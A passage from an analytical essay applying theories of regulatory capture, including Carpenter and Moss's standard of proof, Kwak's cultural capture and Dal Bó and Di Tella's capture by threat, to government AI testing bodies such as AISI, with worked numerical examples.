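The requirement to show a shift in policy is hard to apply to a young institution. AISI consulted developers when it set its first priorities, so it may have had no earlier, independent policy to shift from. A researcher could instead compare its priorities with her own model of the public interest, but her case would then depend almost entirely on that model, which is the most disputed part of the argument.

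Almost no case cleanly passes Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board's treatment of new airlines, one of Stigler's examples, comes closest. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that regulators like the Board had generally favoured those they were supposed to regulate. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss call the proof that the airlines caused the policy "elusive".

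Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) explains why statistics alone rarely establish whether an agency is captured. Several generations of researchers have found that agencies' decisions correlate with what industry wants, but few have shown that capture is the cause. Officials may instead be following elected politicians who favour business. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found something like this in mine safety, where enforcement changed with the political leadership and with public attention to accidents. Officials may also have good reasons for treating some firms differently, as a tester would if it spent less time on a company with excellent safeguards. Or the public and the industry may want the same thing. For example, AISI and a developer both want to fix a flaw that could help someone make a weapon, so their agreement about it isn't evidence of capture.

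Carpenter looks for ways to support qualified claims with both statistics and qualitative evidence, and encourages scholars to name the mechanism they have in mind. According to Martin Lodge's review, *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* (2014), the chapter also distinguishes signs of capture in a statute from those in an agency's behaviour. In the EU, lobbying over the AI Act's computing threshold would therefore call for different evidence than leniency by the AI Office in applying it.

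The legal scholar Cary Coglianese adds, in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, that influence, unlike lobbying, can't be observed directly, so an analyst has to estimate what officials would have done if the industry hadn't lobbied them. Even the industry's benefit can be unclear. If lobbying reduces the cost of a rule from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, the firms are better off than under the stricter rule but worse off than with no rule. The public may not have lost anything if the stricter rule would have cost far more than it was worth.

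Capture is even harder to diagnose when regulators depend on industry expertise. Nolan McCarty uses a mathematical model to show that regulators of a complex industry may favour it in their decisions even while pursuing the public interest, because they need specialised information that the firms have. The public may still prefer this arrangement to a ban or to no regulation. If the model applies to AISI, it would have to defer to developers somewhat to learn anything from them. But the model assumes that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do, which Wallach considers highly questionable. This assumption seems especially doubtful for frontier AI, because developers can also fail to discover what their models can do.

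### Strong and weak capture

Most of these difficulties concern whether an industry has influenced a regulator at all. Carpenter and Moss also ask how much damage the influence does. They call capture weak if it reduces the public's net benefit from regulation but leaves it positive, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation of the activity, or with a completely new policy and agency.

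Moss and Carpenter put this into a simple equation. Let B be the benefit of a regulation to the public, K its cost, and C the loss due to capture, which includes both lost benefits and added costs. The public's net benefit is

W = B − K − C

If any positive net benefit makes a regulation worth having, capture is strong when C exceeds B − K. The same amount of industry influence can therefore be weak capture of a very valuable programme and strong capture of a marginal one.

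Carpenter and Moss judge the strength of capture by comparison with having no such regulation, so capture could be weak even if officials acted wholly in the industry's interest, as long as the public still benefited overall. For example, a testing body might look only for the flaws that developers wanted help with. Industry would control its entire programme, but if the developers then fixed the flaws, the public would be safer than without the testing. Conversely, a small amount of influence could make a programme that was barely worth its cost worse than no programme. Carpenter and Moss expect extensive influence and strong capture to go together in practice, though far from perfectly, and they suspect that both are rare.

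Carpenter has not always defined strong and weak capture this way. In the ProMarket essay, he describes strong capture as industry effectively writing and carrying out the policy, and cites US medical device regulation as an example of weak capture. The 2014 definition is more useful to a government deciding whether to keep a testing body, because it depends on whether the public would be worse off without that body rather than on who is in control.

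### Corrosive capture and the drug regulator

Stigler wrote mostly about what Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture, in which an industry seeks more regulation to keep out competitors. They use "corrosive capture" for cases where organised firms make regulation weaker than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest, usually to save themselves the cost of rules and enforcement. They think corrosive capture is now probably much more common.

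Corrosive capture can take technical forms. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federal thrifts and national banks. Banks can also choose the market or legal form that puts them under the least demanding regulator. Carpenter and Moss are readier to suspect capture when an agency weakens regulation than when a legislature does, because elections give voters some say over the legislature. Where corrosive capture is strong, it may be better to replace the agency, as France did with its medicines regulator after a drug scandal, than to do without one.

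Carpenter tests the idea on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The agency looks like an ideal target for capture. According to a summary of his chapter *Corrosive Capture?* (2014), it controls access to the market for an industry with global sales approaching $1 trillion and considerable political and cultural power. Yet according to Wallach, Carpenter finds evidence against the old story that the agency protects established companies from competition. He is more sympathetic to the claim that drug companies' fees have let the industry "shape the conversation about how drugs ought to be regulated", leading to hurried and lax reviews.

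The fees pay for FDA staff, and Congress has to renew them every five years. Before each renewal, the agency and the industry negotiate recommendations to Congress and a letter setting out the agency's goals. Carpenter told the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that the system was "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda" (*FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached*). The fees don't make the FDA independent of politicians either, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) points out that the agency stops collecting them during government shutdowns.

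The harm from faster reviews is less certain than critics of the fees suggest. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that critics of the industry thought its money had allowed unsafe drugs onto the market, while patient groups and investors thought the FDA was too slow and too strict. A quick approval helps the company, but it also helps patients if the drug works. To show corrosive capture, an analyst would need evidence that industry pressure made reviews faster than patients' interests justified.

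AISI doesn't depend on fees, but it works to the developer's timetable, which can leave no time for its slower tests. A developer might set a short deadline only because it is racing a competitor. It would look more like corrosive capture if developers repeatedly used short deadlines to avoid particular tests and AISI accepted this. Other forms of corrosion at a testing body could include vaguer wording in reports, a higher threshold for calling a result serious, or delays in publishing results.

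### How a testing body could do more harm than good

Suppose a testing body prevents harm worth 100 units to the public each year and costs 20 to run. Its net benefit is 80, so capture is strong only if it causes a loss of more than 80. Now suppose developers persuade the body to shorten its tests and drop the awkward ones, so that it prevents only half as much harm. The public still gains 30 a year, so the capture is weak.

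The body also reassures people. Suppose developers advertise its involvement, and customers and ministers therefore take fewer precautions, at a cost of 40.

| | Harm prevented | Running cost | Cost of misplaced trust | Net benefit | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No industry influence | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 | None |
| Weaker tests | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | Weak |
| Weaker tests and false assurance | 50 | 20 | 40 | −10 | Strong |

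The public would now be better off without the body, even though the harm it still prevents outweighs its running costs. Closing it would raise the public's net benefit from −10 to zero. Ending the misplaced trust while keeping the weakened tests would raise it to 30.

Weaker tests could produce strong capture without any false assurance, but only if they became almost useless. In the example, the harm prevented would have to fall from 100 to below 20. Even if it fell to zero, the public would lose only the 20 that the body costs to run. AISI's budget is small compared with the damage a serious cyberattack or an engineered pathogen could do, so AISI doesn't need to prevent much harm to justify it.

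A regulator with powers can do much more damage directly, for example by shutting out competitors for decades. AISI and the US centre have no such powers, so any harm they did beyond wasting their budgets would come mainly from what other people believe about them. That harm has no obvious limit, so a testing body without powers would be most likely to reach strong capture by giving false assurance.

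Olney's letter already contains this idea, despite its limits as evidence about the railways. He valued a commission that could satisfy the public without doing much supervising, and he expected it to protect the railways from harsher laws. Carpenter and Moss comment that an industry can answer its critics by pointing to the regulator's existence. In his chapter on the FDA, Carpenter makes the related point that the agency's power over drug approvals can protect the public or give it "false confidence".

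Misplaced trust in AI testing could lead a hospital to buy a chatbot without checking it properly because government experts had examined the underlying model, perhaps for different dangers. It could also lead a minister to delay a law, or a developer to cut back its own testing in the belief that AISI would catch anything serious, much as the base-model companies in Laufer and colleagues' model did less when they could rely on others. In each case, an analyst would have to work out what the hospital, minister or developer would have done without AISI, so the 40 in the example is the hardest number to replace with a real one.

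AISI's refusal to certify models as safe is a sensible precaution against this. It probably works better for people who read AISI's own documents than for customers who hear only that AISI tested the product. AISI's confidentiality may weaken the precaution, because some people will take its silence about a model as a good sign.

False assurance can also arise without capture. If AISI honestly misses a dangerous ability and people trust the result, they may suffer the same harm as if a developer had pressured the testers. But C includes only losses due to capture. If the whole loss in the last row of the table came from honest errors, the programme would still be bad, but Carpenter and Moss would not call it captured. A developer that deliberately restricted a test and then advertised the clean result would be much closer to what they mean by capture.

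### Does the intent requirement hide real capture?

Reviewers have mostly worried that the standard is too strict. Lodge, who admires the book, writes that the definition sets a high barrier, and Wallach calls it "exceptionally demanding". Wallach's main concern is the difficulty of identifying the public interest, but proving intent may be harder for anyone studying AI testing. Companies have little reason to write down that they want to mislead the public, and AISI's non-disclosure agreements keep its staff quiet. A developer could put improper pressure on a tester without leaving any evidence that an outsider would see.

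The requirement may also exclude cases in which nobody intended anything improper. James Kwak's chapter in the same volume describes regulators who adopt an industry's view of the world through ordinary contact with its people. Carpenter and Moss accept this as a possible mechanism but count it as capture only if firms set out to produce the result and it harms the public.

Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that their high standard of proof may lead them to miss real cases of capture. They argue that over-diagnosis is currently "far more common", so a stricter standard should do more good than harm. This argument is reasonable for academics writing about well-documented agencies, but it is weaker for AISI, where much of the relevant evidence is confidential and outsiders can learn very little from a failure to prove capture.

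The strict standard also causes less trouble if people don't wait for proof before taking precautions. A shop can lock its till without the evidence a court would need to convict someone of theft. Carpenter and Moss expect citizens and policymakers to make practical judgments on inconclusive data almost all the time. A government could reasonably protect its testers from industry pressure because capture is plausible, and apply the three requirements only to claims that capture has already happened.

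Wallach also finds that some of the book's contributors don't keep to the standard. Susan Webb Yackee, for example, infers capture at the Department of Transportation because an industry participated heavily in rule-making and consistently succeeded. She offers no explicit account of the public interest, and Wallach objects that her data can't show whether businesses won through capture or because they had better arguments. If AISI often changed its draft reports after hearing from developers, an observer would face the same problem, since some of the changes would presumably correct mistakes.

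The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner suggests in his chapter that it might be better to retire the term "capture." He argues that modern disputes are mostly about how strict rules should be, and that the term made more sense when agencies ran whole industries like cartels. Carpenter and Moss agree that regulation has changed but keep the term because their definition includes efforts to weaken rules.

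Wallach suspects that the word "capture" survives because it is useful in arguments. Someone who calls an agency captured no longer has to explain what is wrong with its policy, and can dismiss its defenders as tools of the industry. He concedes that this sometimes turns out well. The loose theories of the 1970s helped open up air travel and trucking to competition, and he regards the public benefits as beyond serious dispute. But a critic who thinks that AISI's tests are too short, or that it publishes too little, can make that case without first proving that a developer is responsible.

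## Kwak on influence through identity, status and relationships

Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof is hardest to meet when officials help an industry because they sincerely agree with it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, traces such agreement to officials' ordinary contact with people in the industry.

### Why did regulators side with the banks?

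In 1992 Barbara Smiley, who lived in California, sued Citibank, claiming that its late fees on her credit card broke California law. While the case was in the courts, the main federal regulator of national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), proposed a rule that counted late fees as "interest". This meant that only the law of the state where Citibank had its card business would apply. Citibank had chosen that state, South Dakota, for its favourable rules. Twenty-five states backed Smiley in the Supreme Court, while fifteen states, the bankers' trade association and the OCC backed Citibank. The Court deferred to the OCC and Citibank won, although the judges acknowledged that the agency seemed to have written its rule because of the lawsuit.

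Other agencies were just as helpful to the banks. The Federal Reserve declined to enforce consumer protection laws against nonbank lenders that belonged to banking groups. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks calculate their capital with their own models, which allowed them to borrow more. In 2003 the OCC proposed to override more state laws and received over 2,700 letters. The vast majority of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan, but the agency did not change its main point. Several such policies contributed to the financial crisis that began in 2007.

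This looks like capture, but Kwak doesn't think anyone can prove it in the strict sense. A sensible policy can turn out badly through bad luck, though he is highly sceptical that the crisis was a fluke. The policies also had respectable defences at the time. For example, a bank that can charge late payers directly doesn't have to raise the interest rate for everyone else, so the OCC's rule might have made credit cheaper. Some decisions are harder to excuse, such as when the Office of Thrift Supervision let the lender IndyMac backdate new capital so that it looked healthier than it was. But Kwak won't say that deregulation as a whole went against the public interest as people could have understood it then.

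Staff moved freely between the agencies and Wall Street, but ProMarket, introducing an interview with Kwak, notes that there was no evidence that regulators knowingly acted against the public interest or took money to do so. The regulators seem to have believed what the banks told them. Economists disputed those ideas at the time, however, so Kwak asks why almost a whole community of officials accepted them.

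Kwak argues that an industry can influence regulators through what he calls cultural capture. It works through shared understandings that people rarely state, and it can get the industry the same results as ordinary capture. He describes three mechanisms, identity, status and relationships, which often overlap. A regulator might meet a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school, earns several times as much and has children at the same school as hers. The regulator may see the lawyer as one of her own group, look up to her and want to stay on good terms with her. The mechanisms can also work separately. A regulator who feels no kinship with bankers might still want to stay on good terms with a lawyer she sees at the school gate.

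### Identity

People favour members of their own group even when the group was formed at random or by some trivial trait. Psychologists and economists test this by sorting strangers into such groups and having them play games for money. In one experiment that Kwak cites, participants gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. In another, participants trusted their own group more and behaved more honestly towards it. In the Swiss army's joint officer training programme, participants also trusted people in their own randomly assigned platoon more than people in other platoons.

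Kwak also draws on the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who argue that people get satisfaction from behaving as they think a member of their group should. This matters for regulation because officials have a view of their own role as well as feelings about bankers. An official who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will probably be more receptive to the argument for treating late fees as interest than one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary people against big companies, even if both want consumers to be better off.

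Few bank regulators before the crisis saw themselves as defenders of consumers. Congress did not create a federal agency with that as its main task until 2010, when it set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. When the bureau's staff first visited one large financial company, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of them. The person, who worked for another bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." By contrast, people who join the Environmental Protection Agency usually have strong views about protecting the environment. Kwak thinks this may help explain why observers often cite the agency as one that industry has not captured.

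### Status

In one experiment, researchers gave participants a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars". The participants thought the title reflected their scores, but it was effectively random. The stars then got better offers in an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In similar experiments, high-status players did better in a market even when everyone could see that status was assigned at random.

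People also copy those they look up to, and this is more relevant to regulation. In an experiment on charitable giving, low-status participants tended to follow a high-status donor's example, while high-status participants were less likely to follow a low-status donor's. Kwak mentions a society in which people listen more to great turtle hunters than to others, although being good at hunting turtles is not direct evidence of skill in public affairs. People defer in this way most when they find it hard to learn for themselves.

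Wall Street had high status before 2007. It was rich, and films and novels had made it glamorous. At the peak, financial firms hired 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. Famous economists also supported it. An official deciding how much capital banks should hold had to choose between an old rule and new statistical models. The old rule treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. She might not understand the new models, but Nobel laureates supported them.

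Kwak concedes that academic support may be a fair guide to whether a theory is correct. This makes the influence of status hard to condemn outright, because an official who ignored experts would often do worse. The example of the turtle hunters suggests a way to decide when officials should listen to experts. A developer's engineers probably know more than a government tester about why their model gave a strange answer, and the tester should listen to them about it, but they don't know better than the tester how much risk of an engineered pathogen the public should accept.

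### Relationships

In 2009 the financial blogger Steve Randy Waldman met with senior officials at the US Treasury. He left more sympathetic to them and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". Kwak, who attended a similar briefing a few months later, observes that cookies were the only material benefit the guests received.

People care what others think of them, especially others who can see them and whom they will meet again. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work, unless their shifts rarely overlapped. In an experimental trust game, participants cooperated less when the other player couldn't see what they had done. The researchers kept reshuffling the pairs, so participants had little to gain from building a reputation and probably cooperated because they didn't want to look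 bad.

Regulators feel the same pressure. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite suggest that many cooperate with firms simply because they want a working life without conflict. Consumer groups could exert this pressure too, but they rarely have the staff to visit an agency month after month. Gary Gensler, who chaired the American derivatives regulator, said in 2011 that large institutions and corporations probably accounted for over 90% of 475 recent meetings. Stigler argued that a compact industry organises more easily than the public, and Kwak adds that it can also keep up more friendships.

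None of the experiments tested regulators making policy, and many involved small sums and groups that lasted an afternoon. They make it very plausible that group identity, status and personal relationships affect officials' judgement, but they don't show how much a rule on bank capital would have differed without these influences.

### When these influences should matter most

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most in an industry whose people closely resemble its regulators and share many social connections with them. He also expects it to matter more when the industry has high status and a social purpose that officials can identify with. Technical complexity adds to the effect, particularly when it is hard to tell who would gain from each policy. Officials who can't judge a claim on its merits have to rely on something else, such as whether they trust the person making it. They do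 this more when an issue involves a lot of information and their agency has few people to work through it.

If companies could legally buy decisions, they would find that simpler and more reliable than cultural influence. Cultural influence therefore matters more as law and public scrutiny make payment harder. It can also ease an official's conscience. An official who hopes for a job in banking but thinks of herself as a protector of the public will feel more comfortable if she comes to believe that free markets protect the public best.

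Kwak told ProMarket that the technology industry was a likely place for cultural capture because people see it as the future and its work is very technical. He added that technology companies often face powerful opponents, such as the telecoms firms that fought them over the rules for internet traffic. Frontier AI seems to meet his conditions at least as well as banking did. By his reasoning, the US centre should be more exposed than AISI because it has far fewer people to check what developers tell it.

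### Cognitive capture and information capture

Others had suspected before Kwak that bank regulators had absorbed the banks' outlook. As Kwak recounts, the economist Willem Buiter partly blamed "cognitive regulatory capture" for the Federal Reserve's response to the panic of 2007–2008. He meant that officials had taken on the industry's aims and view of reality "as if by osmosis". Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, used "cognitive capture" to describe regulators working with a bank to solve problems instead of enforcing the existing rules.

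Buiter and Turner described much the same thing as Kwak, but they focused mostly on the state of mind regulators end up in, while Kwak tries to explain how they get there. An official could also reach that state in other ways, such as by reading only research that banks had paid for.

Turner's warning sign doesn't work for AISI, which has no rules to enforce and is supposed to help developers fix flaws. A more useful sign would be testers coming to see a finding as a problem only if the developer agrees.

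The legal scholar Wendy Wagner's idea of information capture differs more clearly from cultural capture. When American agencies make a rule, they must consider everything people submit, so an interest group can overwhelm them with complicated material. This doesn't depend on friendship or admiration, and would work even on officials who detested the industry. Conversely, a regulator with excellent information could still be culturally captured if she read it too charitably. The two can also reinforce each other, because overloaded people take shortcuts, such as believing someone they know.

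AISI does not make rules and has no duty to read everything developers send, so Wagner's version is a minor threat to it. A developer could more easily mislead testers by choosing which internal results to share.

### A survey of Dutch supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan's *I just cannot get you out of my head* (2014), a study from the Dutch central bank, is one of the few attempts to measure any of these influences. It analyses an anonymous survey of 254 supervisors at the central bank and at the Netherlands' other financial supervisor, which oversees how firms treat their customers. About half of Dutch supervisors come from the financial industry, and those in the sample had worked in it for nearly five years on average.

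The supervisors rated their agreement with six statements about the financial sector on a scale from 1 to 7. One was "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". The average rating was 3.2, slightly below the midpoint, so the typical supervisor did not identify strongly with the industry. Four more statements measured how strongly they identified with being a supervisor. The measure of performance was how they thought their boss would rate their work.

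Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more, though the correlation was only 0.17. Those who identified with it more also reported doing their jobs slightly worse. After controlling for other factors, a one-standard-deviation increase in identification was associated with a 0.17-standard-deviation fall in reported performance.

This link depended on how much people identified with their own profession. If P is a supervisor's professional identification, in standard deviations above or below the average, the regression gives

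change in performance = −0.20 + 0.17 × P

for each standard deviation of identification with the industry. For someone one standard deviation below average on professional identification, the change is −0.37. For someone one standard deviation above average, it is only −0.03. Veltrop and de Haan conclude that a strong sense of being a supervisor protects people from the effects of feeling close to the industry.

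Their result is weaker than it sounds. Without any adjustment, identification with the industry had almost no correlation with performance (−0.05). The link appears mainly after adjusting for professional identification, because supervisors who felt close to finance also tended to feel close to their own profession, which was associated with better performance. Going by the study's correlations, this adjustment alone would take the figure from −0.05 to about −0.16. The adjustment is legitimate, but the supervisors who identified most with banks did not report noticeably worse performance.

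The measure of performance is a bigger problem. It used statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties", which might be true of a supervisor who was far too lenient with banks. Veltrop and de Haan write that supervisors from the industry are more lenient, but they did not measure leniency. The survey is decent evidence that people carry an attachment to their old industry into a supervisory job, although people who liked finance more may also have stayed in it longer. It provides very little evidence about what these supervisors let banks do.

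### Sincere belief or capture?

The Dutch survey illustrates how hard it is to identify cultural capture. An official who sides with an industry may be culturally captured, or she may have heard both arguments and preferred the industry's. She will sincerely believe she is right in either case, so to tell them apart a researcher would have to know what she would have believed if she had mixed with different people. The SSRC, an American social science organisation with a research programme on the subject, points out that culture and capture are each hard to measure, and that people disagree about when influence becomes "undue".

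Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. He lists other reasons for financial deregulation: academic finance seemed to support it, conservative think tanks promoted it, and voters elected presidents who appointed officials already committed to it. People also valued status and friendship long before the 1990s, so these alone can't explain why regulators became more accommodating then. Kwak reasonably replies that the same tendencies had more effect because finance had become more complicated and better paid, and spent more on lobbying, but this is hard to test.

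Two years later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) wrote more bluntly, "I completely concede the identification problem," meaning the inability to isolate a cause. He admitted that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient explanations and that nobody collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. But he thought a newly published email from the SEC came close to conclusive evidence of cultural capture.

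Abacus was a mortgage investment that Goldman Sachs created for a hedge fund that wanted to bet against American housing. The SEC sued Goldman in 2010 for misleading the investors on the other side of the bet, and the bank paid $550 million without admitting wrongdoing. The agency charged only one individual, a mid-level trader. James Kidney, an SEC trial lawyer, had wanted to pursue more senior people, and after he retired he gave a reporter internal emails about the case. According to ProPublica's *Why Haven't Bankers Been Punished?*, Reid Muoio, who led the SEC's team on complex mortgage securities, wrote to colleagues, "Most of our civil defendants are good people who have done one bad thing." Kidney warned another official against adopting the thinking of the people behind such deals and joining "the Wall Street Elders".

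Kwak thought Muoio was going easy on defendants because he saw them as people like himself. Kwak also suspected that some SEC staff wanted to feel part of Wall Street's sophisticated club, whether or not they wanted jobs there.

Muoio told ProPublica that he couldn't imagine any basis for a charge of capture, since he had never worked in industry or finance and had brought major cases against banks and senior executives. That career counts against the revolving door as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out the influence of status or fellow feeling, which can affect regulators who have never worked on Wall Street. Muoio also had legal grounds for opposing a wider case. The SEC had direct evidence of misleading statements to use against the trader but not against the hedge fund, and he feared that adding weaker claims would hurt the case against the trader. Kwak couldn't judge whether the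 agency would have won the case that Kidney wanted.

So the email shows sympathy for defendants, but it doesn't show that sympathy changed the decision. Kidney's explanation also differs from Kwak's. He thought officials became gun-shy because their bosses, Congress and the industry criticised them. That is closer to fear than to admiration. To fix it, a government would have to protect its staff from attack, which would do little about their friendships.

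Better evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which in 2009 asked David Beim of Columbia University to examine how it supervised banks. According to Beim's report, as quoted by ProMarket, a number of people believed that supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and had therefore been less forceful in finding and following up problems. This is still opinion, but it describes a pattern across many decisions and links it to weaker supervision. It does not establish whether the deference came from admiration, acquaintance or orders from above.

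The vagueness of the idea also makes it easy to abuse. An official accused of unconsciously admiring bankers has no evidence to offer comparable to the bank statements she could show if accused of taking a bribe. She can only deny it, and her accuser can reply that anyone influenced unconsciously would do the same. Wallach's complaint about critics who dismiss their opponents as tools of industry therefore applies especially to cultural capture. This is a good reason not to accuse individual officials of cultural capture, but the influence may still be real.

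### Capture that nobody intended

The other main objection is that cultural capture may lack the intent that Carpenter and Moss require of firms. Under their definition, officials can be captured without realising it, but a change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if firms worked to bring it about for their own benefit.

Much of what Kwak describes would fail this test. In 2014 he wrote that cultural capture is not necessarily capture as the editors define it, although he had no doubt that sophisticated interest groups try to bring it about. When ProMarket asked him whether firms pursue it on purpose, he called it "not conspiratorial" and largely a side effect of ordinary business, but he could easily imagine firms exploiting it. When he worked in business, he and his colleagues looked for as many social connections as they could find before calling on a big company.

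A developer that invites testers to dinner so that they will go easy on its next model would meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent, if anyone could prove the motive, but a developer whose engineers just get on well with the testers would not. The tests might be equally compromised in both cases, and that harm matters more to a government that wants reliable results than whether the influence counts as capture. Intent still matters when the government chooses a remedy, because punishing companies won't stop influence they never set out to exert.

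Carpenter and Moss also expect cultural capture to weaken rules more often than it creates barriers to competitors. Firms can all agree to argue for lighter regulation, whereas an entry barrier helps some and hurts others. In AI testing, this suggests looking for easier tests and less critical reports rather than favouritism towards the largest developers.

### What to look for inside an AI testing body

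Cultural capture should have the most effect where testers have to use their judgement. Reviewers approve AISI's methods in advance, so sympathy has little room to affect an automated score. It has more room to affect whether testers find a result worrying enough to order slower tests, whether they accept an innocent explanation for it, and how they word the report. The effect should also be weaker in a "capture the flag" exercise, where the model either succeeds or fails, than in newer areas without settled methods.

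If identity matters, testers who see developers' safety staff as part of their own group will accept explanations from them that they would question from an outside academic. If status matters, testers will check a claim from a famous laboratory less than the same claim from an obscure company. If relationships matter, testers who talk to a developer's evaluators every week will write gentler reports than colleagues who see only the data. These effects should grow with time. Olney similarly predicted in his letter that the railway commission would side more with the railways as it got older.

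These patterns differ from what the economic theory predicts. If testers were lenient mainly when a developer had a lot of money at stake in a launch, Stigler or Laffont and Tirole would explain the leniency better than Kwak. Checking this would require comparing how testers treated flaws of similar severity.

A testing body could check some of this by experiment, because a tester's judgement of a transcript is easy to repeat. Kwak thought experiments impractical for regulatory policy, since nobody can run a banking rule twice with different officials. AISI could give the same results to two groups of staff, hide the developer's name from one group, and compare how serious each group thought the findings were. It could also choose at random which testers deal directly with the company. If the ratings matched in both comparisons, that would be good evidence that status and relationships were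 not affecting how testers read results, though they might still affect which tests the institute chose to run.

The Dutch survey suggests that a strong professional identity might protect testers, but it may work less well in AI than in banking. Veltrop and de Haan expected it to help because supervisors and bankers are in many ways rival groups. Government testers and developers' safety researchers do similar work, and some have held both kinds of job, so they may think of themselves as one profession. A tester who identified strongly with that profession might feel closer to the developer's staff. If testers saw their job mainly as protecting the public from dangerous AI, they would be more like the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, and under Kwak's theory they would defer less.

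AISI's record of breaking through safeguards is only weak evidence against cultural capture, because developers usually want to know about those flaws. Findings that a developer had reason to resist would be stronger evidence, such as a conclusion that its model was much more dangerous than the company had said. Comparing drafts of reports from before and after testers discussed them with the developer would also provide stronger evidence. If the changes made findings harsher about as often as milder, and independent experts agreed with most of them, the discussions would look like ordinary correction of mistakes. If the testers who knew a developer's staff best also judged its models most harshly, Kwak's account of relationships would be wrong about that testing body.

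## Whether dependence on voluntary access softens the findings

A government tester might go easy on a developer even if she neither likes nor admires its staff, because the developer can stop giving her models. AISI and the US centre have no legal power to demand them.

Sceptics conclude that a testing body will learn not to offend companies that can deny it access. Hatheway grants that the US centre's security evaluations may be rigorous, but argues that they are not independent of industry influence. The centre describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" within government, which is an unusual role for an independent examiner. She also notes that outside researchers who lack a relationship with the labs often can't get full access to models. If so, a testing body that already has such a relationship has good reason to protect it.

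The opposing argument is that AISI can publish more or less what it likes because developers need it too much to shut it out. OpenAI and Anthropic have credited it in their system cards with finding vulnerabilities in their models. A company that withdrew access would lose that help and the boost to its reputation. People would also ask what it was hiding, and ministers would have a new reason to legislate.

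### Capture by threat

In most economic models of influence, including Laffont and Tirole's, companies offer something that officials want. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) instead studies interest groups that punish officials.

The policymaker in Dal Bó and Di Tella's model wants to be re-elected, and chance events affect which policies are good. Without any interest groups, he always chooses the good policy, because that is how he keeps his job. Dal Bó and Di Tella then add a "nasty" group that can harass him, for instance by feeding the press stories about his private life. He now has to weigh re-election against the harassment. Roughly, he still chooses the good policy when it is much better than the one the group wants, but he may give in when it is only slightly better. Needed reforms can therefore come late.

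The policymaker in this model can be honest and able. He takes no money and does not come to share the group's opinions, so he would not count as captured under either Stigler's theory or Kwak's. The model is much closer to James Kidney's explanation of the SEC's caution, that officials had become gun-shy.

Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that the public should make it harder to pressure politicians and make holding office more rewarding, presumably because people will put up with more to keep a job they value. A rational public might even ignore bad press about a politician's personal life, which would deprive pressure groups of one way to threaten politicians.

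In *Plata o Plomo?*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) model groups that can use both bribes and punishment, the "silver" and "lead" of the Spanish title. They find that punishment makes public office less attractive, so fewer able people seek it.

Threats also make bribes cheaper. In the earlier example based on Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency lost $20 million by hiding a finding, and the company had to spend $40 million to make up for that. Suppose the company can also make the agency $15 million worse off for reporting the finding. Hiding it then leaves the agency only $5 million worse off than reporting it, and the company can make up for that with $10 million. If the threatened loss is more than $20 million, the company doesn't have to pay anything. As long as the agency believes the threat, the company doesn't have to carry it out and may never have to mention it.

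A developer could punish a testing body by withdrawing its access. The threat works only if the testers believe the developer would carry it out, and they may doubt that if excluding AISI would badly hurt the developer.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The following calculation is a simple illustration and not part of Dal Bó and Di Tella's model. A testing body has found a flaw and has to decide whether to publish it. Publication brings a benefit B, but there is a probability q that the developer will respond by ending access for good. Access is worth A in each later round of testing. The body discounts the future by a factor d, so access in the next round is worth dA today, access in the round after that is worth d²A, and so on. These add up to dA/(1 − d). The body publishes if

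B ≥ q·d·A/(1 − d)

With B = 3, A = 1 and d = 0.9, all future access is worth 9, so the body publishes only if q is at most one third. The answer changes a lot with the importance of the finding:

| Benefit of publishing (B) | Highest risk of exclusion the body will accept (q) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 6% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 9 or more | Any |

Like the harassed policymaker, the body gives in unless a lot depends on its doing the right thing. AISI already shares its findings privately with the developer and other parts of government, so B is only the extra benefit of telling the public. B may be quite small if the developer has fixed the flaw before publication.

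The body could also publish a milder report. Suppose that exclusion would mean a loss of 9. If the full report has a benefit of 3 and a 30% risk of exclusion, its net value is 3 − 2.7 = 0.3. If the milder report has a benefit of 2 and a 10% risk, its net value is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. The body would publish the full report if the only alternative were silence, but it publishes the milder one when it has that option. An outsider who counted its critical reports would not notice any difference.

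This result depends heavily on the assumption that exclusion is permanent. If the developer shut the body out for only three rounds, the loss would be 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.4, which is less than 3, so the body would publish even if it were certain to be punished. Unreliable access has a similar effect. Suppose access has a one-in-five chance of ending each round for some unrelated reason, such as a request from a foreign government. All future access is then worth only about 2.6, and the body again publishes whatever the risk of punishment.

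A developer that excludes the testing body avoids some future embarrassment, but it loses free testing and takes a political risk. That risk is probably greatest for a company that acts alone, because everyone can see which developer has refused.

### What developers allow

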